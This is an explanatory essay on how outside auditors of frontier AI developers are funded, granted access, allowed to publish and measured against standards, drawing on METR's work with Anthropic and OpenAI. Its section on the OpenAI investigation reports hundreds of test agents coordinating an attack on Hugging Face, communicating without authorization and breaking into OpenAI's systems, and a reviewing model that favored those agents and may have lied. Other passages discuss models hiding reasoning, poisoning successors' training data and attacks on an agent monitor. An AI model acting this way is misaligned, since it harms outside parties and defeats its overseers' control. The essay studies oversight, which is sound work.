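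A developer can still be involved in an audit when the auditor refuses payment. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 under an unpaid agreement, but Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported.

Critics, including the former White House adviser David Sacks, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. In 2022 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million for the Alignment Research Center, which METR was then part of. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. These ties make METR look less independent, but they do not show that anyone influenced its findings, and METR has publicly criticized Anthropic's arguments about risk. A ban on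 money from companies and executives does not cover investors or ordinary employees. This gap may matter more now that Anthropic has listed its shares and its staff have more money to give away.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator raises a more direct conflict of interest. On September 18, 2026, Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* that the consulting firm Accenture would test its models and safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic says it is funding Accenture's work directly because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long run the money "should come from pooled or government sources". *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Anthropic made both statements in the same announcement.

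The two companies were already business partners when they set up a joint business group in December 2025, and Anthropic (2025) said that about 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. Accenture therefore earns money by helping other companies use the product it is evaluating. If its evaluators found a serious flaw in Claude, its consultants might have to explain it to clients they had advised to use Claude. Accenture also plans to evaluate other developers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Accenture's income from Claude work could then give it a reason to judge Anthropic's rivals too harshly.

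On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter setting three minimum conditions for an embedded evaluator to be independent. No frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have "other significant commercial business" with frontier developers, and no payment or reward should depend on its findings. Accenture appears to fail the second. The letter does not rule out payment by the developer. Ruling it out would have disqualified many existing evaluators, but allowing it means an evaluator could still get almost all its income from the companies it examines.

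Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture's revenue is around $70 billion a year, so it could do without Anthropic's money, but Andersen could also have done without Enron's. Accenture is large enough to hire and train evaluators quickly, unlike small nonprofits. Accenture's conflict of interest would matter less if Anthropic always used it alongside evaluators with no commercial ties. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported that six METR employees have worked inside Anthropic since October.

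### Ways to weaken the developer's hold on its auditor

The most popular alternative is a pooled fund. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each leading developer contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company at 2025 levels. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and use it to choose and pay the assessors. A developer could no longer dismiss an auditor for a harsh report. But the developers together would still supply most of the money, and all of them would gain from lenient audits. If contributions were voluntary, a company could also stop paying after a bad result. A compulsory levy would prevent that, but it would need a law and a government body to collect it.

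Random assignment goes further, because it stops a developer from sounding out auditors in advance and leaves an auditor little reason to build a reputation for leniency. In AI, though, there may be only one or two suitable candidates. Apollo Research's specialists in deception, for example, could not easily replace SecureBio's biologists. Each new auditor also has to learn how the developer works, and adds to the number of people who could leak its secrets. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments longer than a year for auditors who have much to learn about each client, such as financial auditors. Longer assignments would suit AI better, but they would bring back some of the familiarity between auditor and developer that random assignment is meant to prevent.

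Regular rotation limits how friendly an auditor and its client can become. Listed companies in Britain have to rotate auditors, and California makes companies change the firms that verify their greenhouse gas emissions every six years. Rotation is a weak remedy if the company picks each replacement. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, because the next auditor also wanted to please the plant. In AI, rotation would also mean losing one of the few teams that understand a developer's systems. Rotating individuals within an evaluation team would keep more of that expertise, though the benefit may be modest, since returning inspectors had a 4% effect on factory audits.

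Cooling-off periods make people wait before moving between a developer and an auditor. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply in both directions. The objection is that many of the people best able to audit a frontier developer have recently worked for one, and a long wait would keep them out while their knowledge goes out of date. The wait might also discourage people from becoming auditors by delaying a later move to better-paid work. A shorter ban that covered only the companies a person had examined or worked for would lose fewer people, but an auditor could still hope for a job at one of those companies after the ban ended.

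AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes compulsory liability insurance as an alternative to licensing private verifiers, because developers would typically choose and pay those verifiers too. The law would require developers to insure against the harm their models cause. An insurer would want to know how likely that harm is before setting a price, and it could lose its own money if the auditor missed a serious flaw, so it would pay for an accurate assessment.

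Trout (2024) proposed that developers pay a disaster insurance fee for each large training run, priced according to risk. The fee would depend on the amount of computing used, which is easy to measure, but if it depended on nothing else, a careful developer would pay as much as a careless one for a run of the same size. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) described an arrangement in which developers would share liability for one another's catastrophes. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals, and they might insure one another, as many of the largest American law firms do. However, they could also have a shared interest in keeping a problem quiet.

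Insurers may not be able to do the job. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see whether their customers' claimed safeguards exist, so they cannot price the risk properly. Insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' security. AI insurers would need outside auditors from the start and would face the same shortage of specialists.

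An insurer might also refuse to pay for an audit that the public badly needs, because an accident could cause far more damage than its policy covers. Suppose the law requires $10 billion of cover and an accident would cause $100 billion of damage. The insurer would bear a tenth of the loss, so halving the chance of that accident would be worth ten times as much to society as to the insurer.

An insurer also has no obvious reason to publish what its auditor finds, and after an accident it would have a reason to contest claims. In an Institute for Law and AI post, a writer who works for an AI insurance start-up asks whether insurers would reduce harm or "merely shield their policyholders from liability with legal maneuvering". A law requiring insurers to publish their auditors' main findings could address part of this problem.

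## What an auditor may see and publish

An auditor with no financial ties to a developer can still miss a defect if the developer decides what the auditor sees, or be unable to disclose one if the developer controls publication. AI companies and their evaluators mostly settle access and publication terms in private contracts, and these terms vary widely.

### Models, information, people and time

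*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides what an evaluator needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model prompts and read its responses. White-box access lets the evaluator examine and alter the model's internal calculations, and grey-box access gives a partial view of them. Useful information includes the model's training data, the company's deployment plans, the results of the company's own tests, and the safeguards around the model.

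Time is often an auditor's scarcest resource. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but the outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. That was enough time to run existing tests, but hardly enough to design new ones or repeat those that failed.

More of one kind of access does not make up for a lack of another. If an evaluator can only ask the model questions, a full description of the training data will not help them find a backdoor, which is a hidden behavior that only a particular input triggers. Deep access to the model is also of little use to an evaluator who has only a few days to work.

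An auditor who wants to judge a company's conduct also needs to talk to its staff and read its internal records. Charnock and colleagues cover only some of this, because they designed their scheme for testing dangerous capabilities. When METR reviewed Anthropic's first sabotage risk report in 2025, Anthropic answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees. METR also read an unredacted draft of a critical review by Anthropic's own Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose views it could not have learned by testing a model.

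Records can also show that the evidence for a claim is weak. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and how it framed its questions, and concluded that the results provided little evidence about the overall risk.

### Three levels of access

In January 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access for evaluators, AL1 to AL3, with each level including everything in the one before it. These differ from the AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues, which describe how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

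| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers, including the reasoning a model writes before it answers; versions without safety training or filters | Risky topics in the training data, the model's standing instructions, summary statements about internal tests, how well the filters perform | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's own data; the probabilities behind each answer | How the company ran its tests; deployment settings | At least 20 business days |
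| AL3 | Internal calculations; direct access to the filters | Detailed contents of the training data, full test reports, the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

Someone who tests only the public product may mistake a model's refusal to help with a biological weapon for an inability to help. AL1 makes this mistake less likely, because the evaluator can question a version that has not learned to refuse. The model's written reasoning may also show whether a poor answer reflects a lack of ability or a deliberate failure. Giving outsiders access to an unrestrained model also creates a security risk. A malicious evaluator, or someone who stole an evaluator's login, could use it to plan a cyberattack.

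An AL1 evaluation can miss rare behavior. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in every 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who asks 1,000 times will miss it about 90% of the time (0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). At AL2 the evaluator can see how likely the model is to choose each possible next word and calculate the chance of that answer directly. Further training can also bring out abilities that no question would reveal. More precise estimates protect the developer too, since a few unlucky samples can make a model look more dangerous than it is. But the same probabilities can reveal commercial secrets such as the model's size and design, and a record of how the evaluator trained away the safeguards would help an attacker.

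Charnock and colleagues suggest AL3 may suit a model far more capable than earlier ones, when the release decision depends on the evaluation. In experiments on models whose weights anyone can download, researchers who altered the internal calculations uncovered harmful behavior that questioning the models had not revealed. An evaluator who can read the full test reports is also less likely to be misled by a company that published only the results it got with its safeguards switched on. AL3 carries the greatest security risk, because an evaluator could use the internal calculations to reconstruct parts of the model, and an attacker who learned the filter thresholds could stay just below them. Charnock and colleagues found no case of an outside evaluator trying white-box access on a closed commercial model, so we do not know how much it would add there.

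They consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for frontier developers. A company can keep the model on its own servers, let evaluators work through a controlled interface, record everything they do and close their accounts automatically at the end. These precautions are common in other industries. But they based the scheme on published research and discussions with experts, and did not measure how many errors each level removes or how often evaluators leak secrets.

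Developers have some reason to worry about leaks. METR's *Updates* records two security incidents at METR in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public-facing systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR (2026) says it restricts which devices and software its staff can use, and lets its researchers view transcripts only from models they have permission to study.

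### Six days at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research's investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is an example of such terms in practice. In July, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing worked together to attack Hugging Face. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits to find out what the agents had done and why.

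On July 28 METR published the questions it thought an outside investigation of such an incident should answer. The next day it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely matched ones that METR had proposed. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behavior. The agreement left out several subjects that a customer or regulator would want to know about:

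- whether the attack was part of a wider pattern
- whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances
- how training had produced the behavior
- how well OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes worked

OpenAI also set the dates covered, from June 26 to July 13. It said it chose June 26 because a model first gained administrator access to one of its internal systems that day, but checking this was outside METR's scope. The dates excluded unauthorized communication between agents during training, which had been going on since May, and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. METR could therefore give a detailed account of one week in July, but could not judge whether OpenAI had missed earlier warnings.

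For the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents that helped plan the attack, or that knew about it but didn't take part. The investigators pointed out the gaps. On the third visit, in mid-August, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts, found with a simpler search for any agent that had used the agents' main message board. The two sets overlapped and totaled about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators also had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

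Because the investigators had both the messages and the transcripts, they could check whether OpenAI had given them everything. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the message board. With only the transcripts, they couldn't have told how many were missing.

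On the third visit, the investigators also corrected a mistake about a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages. They had thought it referred to a stage in a joint project, but it was the name of an agent, usually one that had organized much of the work. If the investigation had ended after the planned two days, the public report could have included this error.

Even then the investigators could not question the main model involved, because OpenAI had shut it down and encrypted it. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they asked for data and OpenAI decided what to provide. They spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading, and OpenAI raised their rate limit for it tenfold between the first visit and the third. About 5% of the agents in the attack had been running on the same model. METR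 noticed that the model tended to favor the agents it was reviewing, and could not rule out that it had lied.

These terms do not fit any of the three access levels. The investigators saw records as detailed as AL3 calls for, including the agents' full reasoning, but had six days instead of 20 and less access to the main model than AL1 provides. Readers could not have learned this from the label "external investigation" alone. METR could include it in its report because OpenAI had agreed at the outset to let METR describe the scope and terms of the work.

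### What OpenAI could remove from the report

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the scope and terms. Almost everything an investigator learns inside a company is non-public, so OpenAI could have removed nearly all the evidence from the report without vetoing any of its conclusions.

METR's protection was a short statement on the report's first page that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions except where noted. METR and OpenAI negotiated the wording that described each redaction. If they had failed to agree on how to describe an important one, OpenAI could still have kept the information secret, but METR would have told readers in the first-page statement that something important was missing.

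Some of the removals made the report harder to check. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. Readers of a paraphrase have to trust that the investigators understood the original, and METR admits it was sometimes unsure what the agents meant. OpenAI also removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model.

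The statement on the first page covered information that OpenAI had removed, but not changes it had suggested. METR disclosed separately that it had edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. A change of emphasis can affect readers as much as a missing fact, and a redaction statement would not cover it. An auditor could publish the company's comments alongside its report, or at least list the changes it made in response.

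### Bargaining over the right to publish

In September 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more freedom. Anthropic's Dario Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". But two people told Reuters that both companies were privately asking for strict control over publication as late as October 5 (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*). One of them said Anthropic's position had softened by October 8.

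Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators say whether it had made major redactions. Reuters also saw a contract between a developer and an evaluator that barred the evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

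The companies feared that evaluators would carry secrets to rivals, so the two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The bar seems reasonable, although the profession is small and each developer would have fewer evaluators to choose from. Having employees watch the evaluators would make it difficult for an employee to tell an evaluator about a problem in confidence.

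On October 14 METR publicly asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to be open about redactions and limits on access. Private interviews had become more important after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers two weeks earlier. Timing matters because a company that cannot block a report may still be able to delay it until after a launch, when customers are already using the model.

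### Anthropic's three tiers of evaluator

The next day Anthropic announced that six METR employees were working inside the company. They have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic has encouraged its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. The METR employees still do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models.

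METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is setting up.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| 2 | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can redact, and the evaluator can dispute redactions in public |
| 3 | Close to an employee's | Similar to tier 2 |

Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings about its risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can object to them in public as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed. In the summer, by contrast, OpenAI could remove anything that was not already public.

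SecureBio is in the first tier. Reuters reported that it is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and that Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom to publish after the review. Anthropic is reasonable to start cautiously with evaluators who are still learning how its models work. But a favorable report from the first tier is weak evidence, because readers cannot know whether Anthropic would have approved an unfavorable one. Evaluators also have a reason to avoid disputes if they hope to be promoted. Anthropic could reduce both problems by setting a date on which evaluators move up automatically unless they have broken a confidentiality rule.

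The agreements OpenAI signed with METR and three other evaluators on November 16 give them much less access than METR has at Anthropic. The redaction practice OpenAI described in October covers confidential information in general, whereas Anthropic's terms for METR name particular categories. OpenAI has nevertheless let outsiders publish unwelcome results. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents and had found several new weaknesses.

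### A report without its main evidence

In late November, METR's list of publications included no assessment that it attributed to the embedding at Anthropic. METR had published a major report on November 5 about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but that report came from earlier work under separate terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, made this distinction in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

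| | Investigation at OpenAI | Study of research speed at Anthropic | Embedding at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Six days in July and August 2026 | August 12 to October 29, 2026 | Since October 2026 |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Any non-public information | Narrowly defined categories |
| What METR can say about removals | Whether they were important to its conclusions | That Anthropic made them, and whether METR's findings depended on them significantly | Why it disagrees with them |

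For the study, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, test scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 times. METR got 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of test scores, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that this figure was higher because METR included unreleased models. The difference is well within the margin of error, but an outsider with access only to the public models could not have known whether the newest ones would change the estimate.

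METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. An auditor can publish a finding like this without revealing secrets.

However, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. "We redacted a lot," McCandlish wrote. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what drove the speedup would show other developers how to go faster and so increase the risk METR was worried about. The argument is serious, but withholding the explanation also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. Outsiders cannot weigh the safety concern against that interest without seeing the evidence.

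METR said that the public had to rely on its judgment more than was ideal, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret some of the data. A second opinion would help most in such cases. For example, METR saw no major obstacle to further rapid progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident of this. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind the conclusion, as thezvi noted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, so other experts cannot tell whether METR overlooked something.

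The report might have been different under the terms of the embedding. News accounts give customer data, legally privileged information and model design as examples of what Anthropic can redact. The reasons for faster research do not obviously fit any of these categories, though some may involve model design. To redact similar evidence from a future report, Anthropic will have to argue that the evidence falls into a permitted category, and METR will be free to disagree publicly.

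### Whether six evaluators can work like bank examiners

Anthropic has compared METR's role to that of the inspectors whom regulators place permanently in the largest banks. The comparison fits in one important way, because an evaluator who stays can watch a decision being made and ask for missing records the same day, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had to be invited back twice. Those three investigators had at most 18 working days among them, the same amount of time that six METR employees put in at Anthropic every three days.

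Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He pointed out that large banks get teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with risk reviews, training records and incident reports. He still prefers the arrangement to nothing, and would treat it as a pilot.

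Six evaluators can test whether a company routinely follows its own rules. Suppose Anthropic's staff skip a required safety check 1% of the time. A random sample of 300 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one of these lapses (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95), and a small team could review that many. But if one incident is hidden among 100,000 records, a sample of 300 has only a 0.3% chance of including it. To find a rare and serious event, the evaluators need a tip from an employee or a reliable way to search all the records. AI tools can do some of the searching, but with the kinds of error that METR reported at OpenAI.

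The calculation also assumes that the evaluators draw the sample themselves from complete records. Near-employee access makes this easier than it was at OpenAI, where the company ran the searches. It would still help if METR listed which parts of Anthropic it had and had not examined, because when METR doesn't mention a team, readers can't tell whether it found no problems there or never looked.

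Bank examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, and adding more evaluators would not change that. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank cannot choose them or turn them away, whereas METR works at Anthropic under a voluntary agreement. Bank regulators also generally keep their examination reports confidential, which works because they can order a bank to fix what they find. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so if the company ignores a warning, METR's main recourse is to publish it. A redaction that would barely affect a bank regulator could therefore deprive METR of most of its influence.

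## What auditors check against and how sure they can be

An auditor with good access and the right to publish still needs something to measure the company against. A clean report could mean that the company followed its own policy, that it met an outside standard, or that its systems are safe, and any one of these can be true without the others.

### Compliance and safety

Compliance with a company's own policy is the easiest to check, because the policy is in writing and the company keeps records of what it did. But the result depends on the policy's wording at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" people develop such weapons and now covers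 AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic's August risk report states that its models may give significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Two auditors checking the same model a few months apart could therefore have reached opposite conclusions about whether it met the threshold.

With an outside standard, the company would no longer write the criteria for its own audit, but Brundage and colleagues found no widely accepted criteria detailed enough for auditing a frontier developer. Most regulations they looked at require a company to have a safety policy but specify little about what it must contain, so the auditor is left checking against the company's own document.

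A developer can comply with its own safety policy and still be unsafe. Suppose the policy requires biological filters on every product the developer sells. An auditor confirms that the filters run on all of them and resist attack, so the company passes. But contractors who rate the models' answers use a separate platform that the policy doesn't cover, and the filters are off there.

Anthropic had a similar gap. The Next Web reported that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological filters did not run on the platforms it used for human feedback. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the logging, so a reviewer who searched the logs would have found nothing. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic called the risk "very low" without considering these platforms.

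Anthropic later had a Claude model search the transcripts. After setting aside those from its own teams and from deliberate attack exercises, the company had 62 high-risk transcripts left. Staff read them all and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still raised its rating for February to "low" and concluded that other gaps it didn't know about were now more likely.

Brundage and colleagues call it an "abstraction error" when an audit is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. To avoid such errors, they want audits to cover internal models, versions built for particular customers, and the computers that store model weights.

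A company can also break its policy without endangering anyone, as Anthropic probably did when it finished a round of evaluations three days late.

### Limited and reasonable assurance

An auditor can establish with near certainty that a manager signed a form but can only estimate whether a system is safe, so readers need to know how thoroughly the auditor checked. Financial auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. In a full audit of annual accounts, they give reasonable assurance. They test records and controls, confirm balances with banks, and state an opinion that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. In a review, which companies often commission for half-year accounts, they give limited assurance. They mostly question management and look for figures that don't fit, and they conclude only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the accounts are wrong. Auditors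 of non-financial claims, such as a company's greenhouse gas emissions, use the same two levels. Reasonable assurance is high but not absolute, because an audit can miss well-hidden fraud.

AI evaluators often state their conclusions in the negative form, such as "We found no evidence that the model can do this." Such a statement can be true even if the evaluator spent only one afternoon looking.

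Brundage and colleagues extend the idea to four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion, not the quality of the company's conduct, so an auditor could conclude with the highest level of assurance that a developer's safeguards are terrible. The access levels AL1 to AL3 describe only what an evaluator can see. The costs below are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What the auditor examines | What it takes on trust |
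|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | One system, through questions and answers; a few internal documents and interviews | Most of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | One or more systems in greater depth; test logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | That the areas it sampled are typical and the company is not deceiving it |
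| AAL-3, high | Years; several million dollars annually | Any system, process or decision, with continuous monitoring of training and releases | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars annually | All of this plus the hardware, with surprise inspections by several independent teams | Very little, such as the soundness of well-studied cryptography |

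An AAL-1 audit catches obvious holes in the safeguards and dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests. It misses abilities that take skill to bring out, and it can't establish whether staff do what the documents describe. Some professions would not call it an audit. At AAL-2, the auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers are using. This exposes sloppiness and cherry-picked results but would probably miss a secret training run. An AAL-1 audit of Anthropic's public product would have missed the unfiltered contractor platforms, and an AAL-2 audit would have found them only if its sample included them.

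Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for every frontier developer and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leaders.

### Why the two highest levels are not yet feasible

At AAL-3 and above, an auditor has to know that it has seen everything relevant, and small omissions can have large consequences. An employee could carry a model out of the building on a USB stick, or a company could train a model it never mentions. One proposed defense is compute accounting, which means tracing what every chip was doing so that no large training run can stay hidden. The accounting would have to be very precise, because if an auditor could explain 98% of a developer's chip time over a year, the missing 2% would be enough to run almost a quarter of all its chips for a month.

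Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would prove a company is keeping its word are often the ones it most needs to protect. Arms control has the same problem. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, are a partial solution. They let a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computation for frontier models. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute to test software that keeps both the model and the evaluator's questions private. At the time of Brundage and colleagues' report, the software had worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

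The auditor also has to keep watching, because someone can switch off a safeguard in seconds. Automated tools for detecting such changes are immature. A simpler method is to put auditors inside the company permanently. The six METR employees whose access CNA reported in October are a step toward that, but AAL-3 requires auditors to have the authority to examine any area of concern, and these employees don't have it.

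In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if serious investment began soon. They called both dates uncertain.

### Safety cases and the purposes of outside assessment

A safety case, the kind of structured argument OpenAI has begun writing for its own reviews, is more useful to an auditor than a set of test scores. The developer starts with a main claim, for example that its models will not meaningfully help anyone build a biological weapon. It then breaks that claim into smaller ones: a filter catches nearly all dangerous requests, every route to the model passes through the filter, and staff will notice if the filter fails. Each smaller claim needs evidence and a list of assumptions, so an auditor can go straight to the weakest one. For Anthropic in February 2026, that would have been the claim that every route passes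 through the filter, which a single contractor platform would have disproved.

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the developers' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, describes three purposes for bringing in outsiders. They can confirm the developer's work by repeating its tests, criticizing its methods or reviewing its whole argument. They can test how robust a conclusion is by applying their own methods, including attacks on the safeguards. Or they can supplement the developer's staff, as when a biologist designs a test for the company to use internally.

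Supplementing the staff is useful, but it gives outsiders no assurance, because the biologist has not judged any of the company's claims. A developer can truthfully announce that it worked with outside experts even if they only supplemented its staff. The Forum also says that developers arrange assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the developer to decide whether a claim needs confirming.

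Reviewing a safety case can expose bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Frontier Model Forum concedes that the documents show how safeguards are supposed to work and may reveal little about how they perform under stress. Reviewers who only read the documents may also miss an attack that a skilled tester would find.

### METR's two verdicts on Anthropic

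METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments of this kind. Two of the reviews show how an auditor can accept a company's conclusion whether or not the auditor accepts its reasoning.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assessed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 acting on their own in ways that led to a later catastrophe. Anthropic made three general claims: the models were unreliable at complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning during such tasks, and were unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. It also examined nine ways a catastrophe could happen, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors.

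METR read test results and internal documents and drew on its own measurements of the models' abilities. It also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a set of assumptions for the company to confirm or deny in writing. One assumption was that Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly reduce a dangerous ability. METR wanted to compare the company's answers with those of employees who had not seen them, but by publication it had managed to interview only one.

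The checklist proved useful. Some kinds of training can teach a model to leave signs of bad intentions out of its written reasoning. Anthropic first answered that it had put negligible pressure of this kind on the reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised its report. The first answer could be wrong without anyone lying, and an auditor that took the company at its word would have repeated the mistake.

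As drafts went back and forth, METR's list of significant issues shrank from six to three. METR still thought that Opus 4 might pursue bad goals by something like instinct, without writing anything down. But it considered the model too limited for this to pose much danger and, based on Anthropic's evidence, agreed that the risk was very low.

Anthropic's argument about the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research, which METR examined in spring 2026, was weaker. The model had outgrown most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) took the survey apart:

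- The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% would have counted as reassuring.
- Five of the 16 first gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those whose answers implied more risk, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question.
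- The survey's title and opening line told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached a danger threshold.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. It also found gaps in the reasoning. Ruling out full automation was not enough, because AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose what to research. Anthropic had also assumed, without argument, that AI research would be automated before other dangerous fields.

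METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report: its own tests, and months of public use with no credible account of the model automating a dangerous science. METR found that the company's argument was not good enough by itself, and an auditor deciding whether to approve the release would have needed it to be, because the months of public use would not have happened yet.

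METR sent Anthropic its objections in March and a draft review in April. It then wrote two versions of the review, one on the report as it stood and one on the report as it expected Anthropic to revise it. The expected revisions were small. Anthropic would make clear that one employee had not directly answered, and would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. The 50% option and the missing arguments stayed on METR's list of problems because rewording could not fix them. METR recommends that readers use the original version.

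Anthropic could have vetoed the May review but let METR publish it without redactions. When a company can veto a review, an unfavorable one is more convincing than a favorable one. The review was also narrow in scope, and METR stated in a footnote that it had not examined the February report's sections on chemical and biological weapons. Those were the sections affected by the unfiltered contractor platforms, and anyone who heard only that METR had reviewed the report could have wrongly assumed that the review covered them.

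Anthropic has since adopted a more exact criterion. Under the July version of its policy, the threshold for automated research is met if progress in AI doubles, plausibly because of AI's own contribution, and the trend looks likely to speed up further. The policy defines doubling as two years' worth of ordinary progress in one year. METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled does not settle whether the threshold was met, because the estimate had a wide margin of error and METR measured well-defined tasks, which are only part of what the policy covers.

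### Findings that go out of date

Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that a developer changes something that matters to an audit's conclusion. After six months, the chance that the audit still describes the system is about 26% (0.95²⁶).

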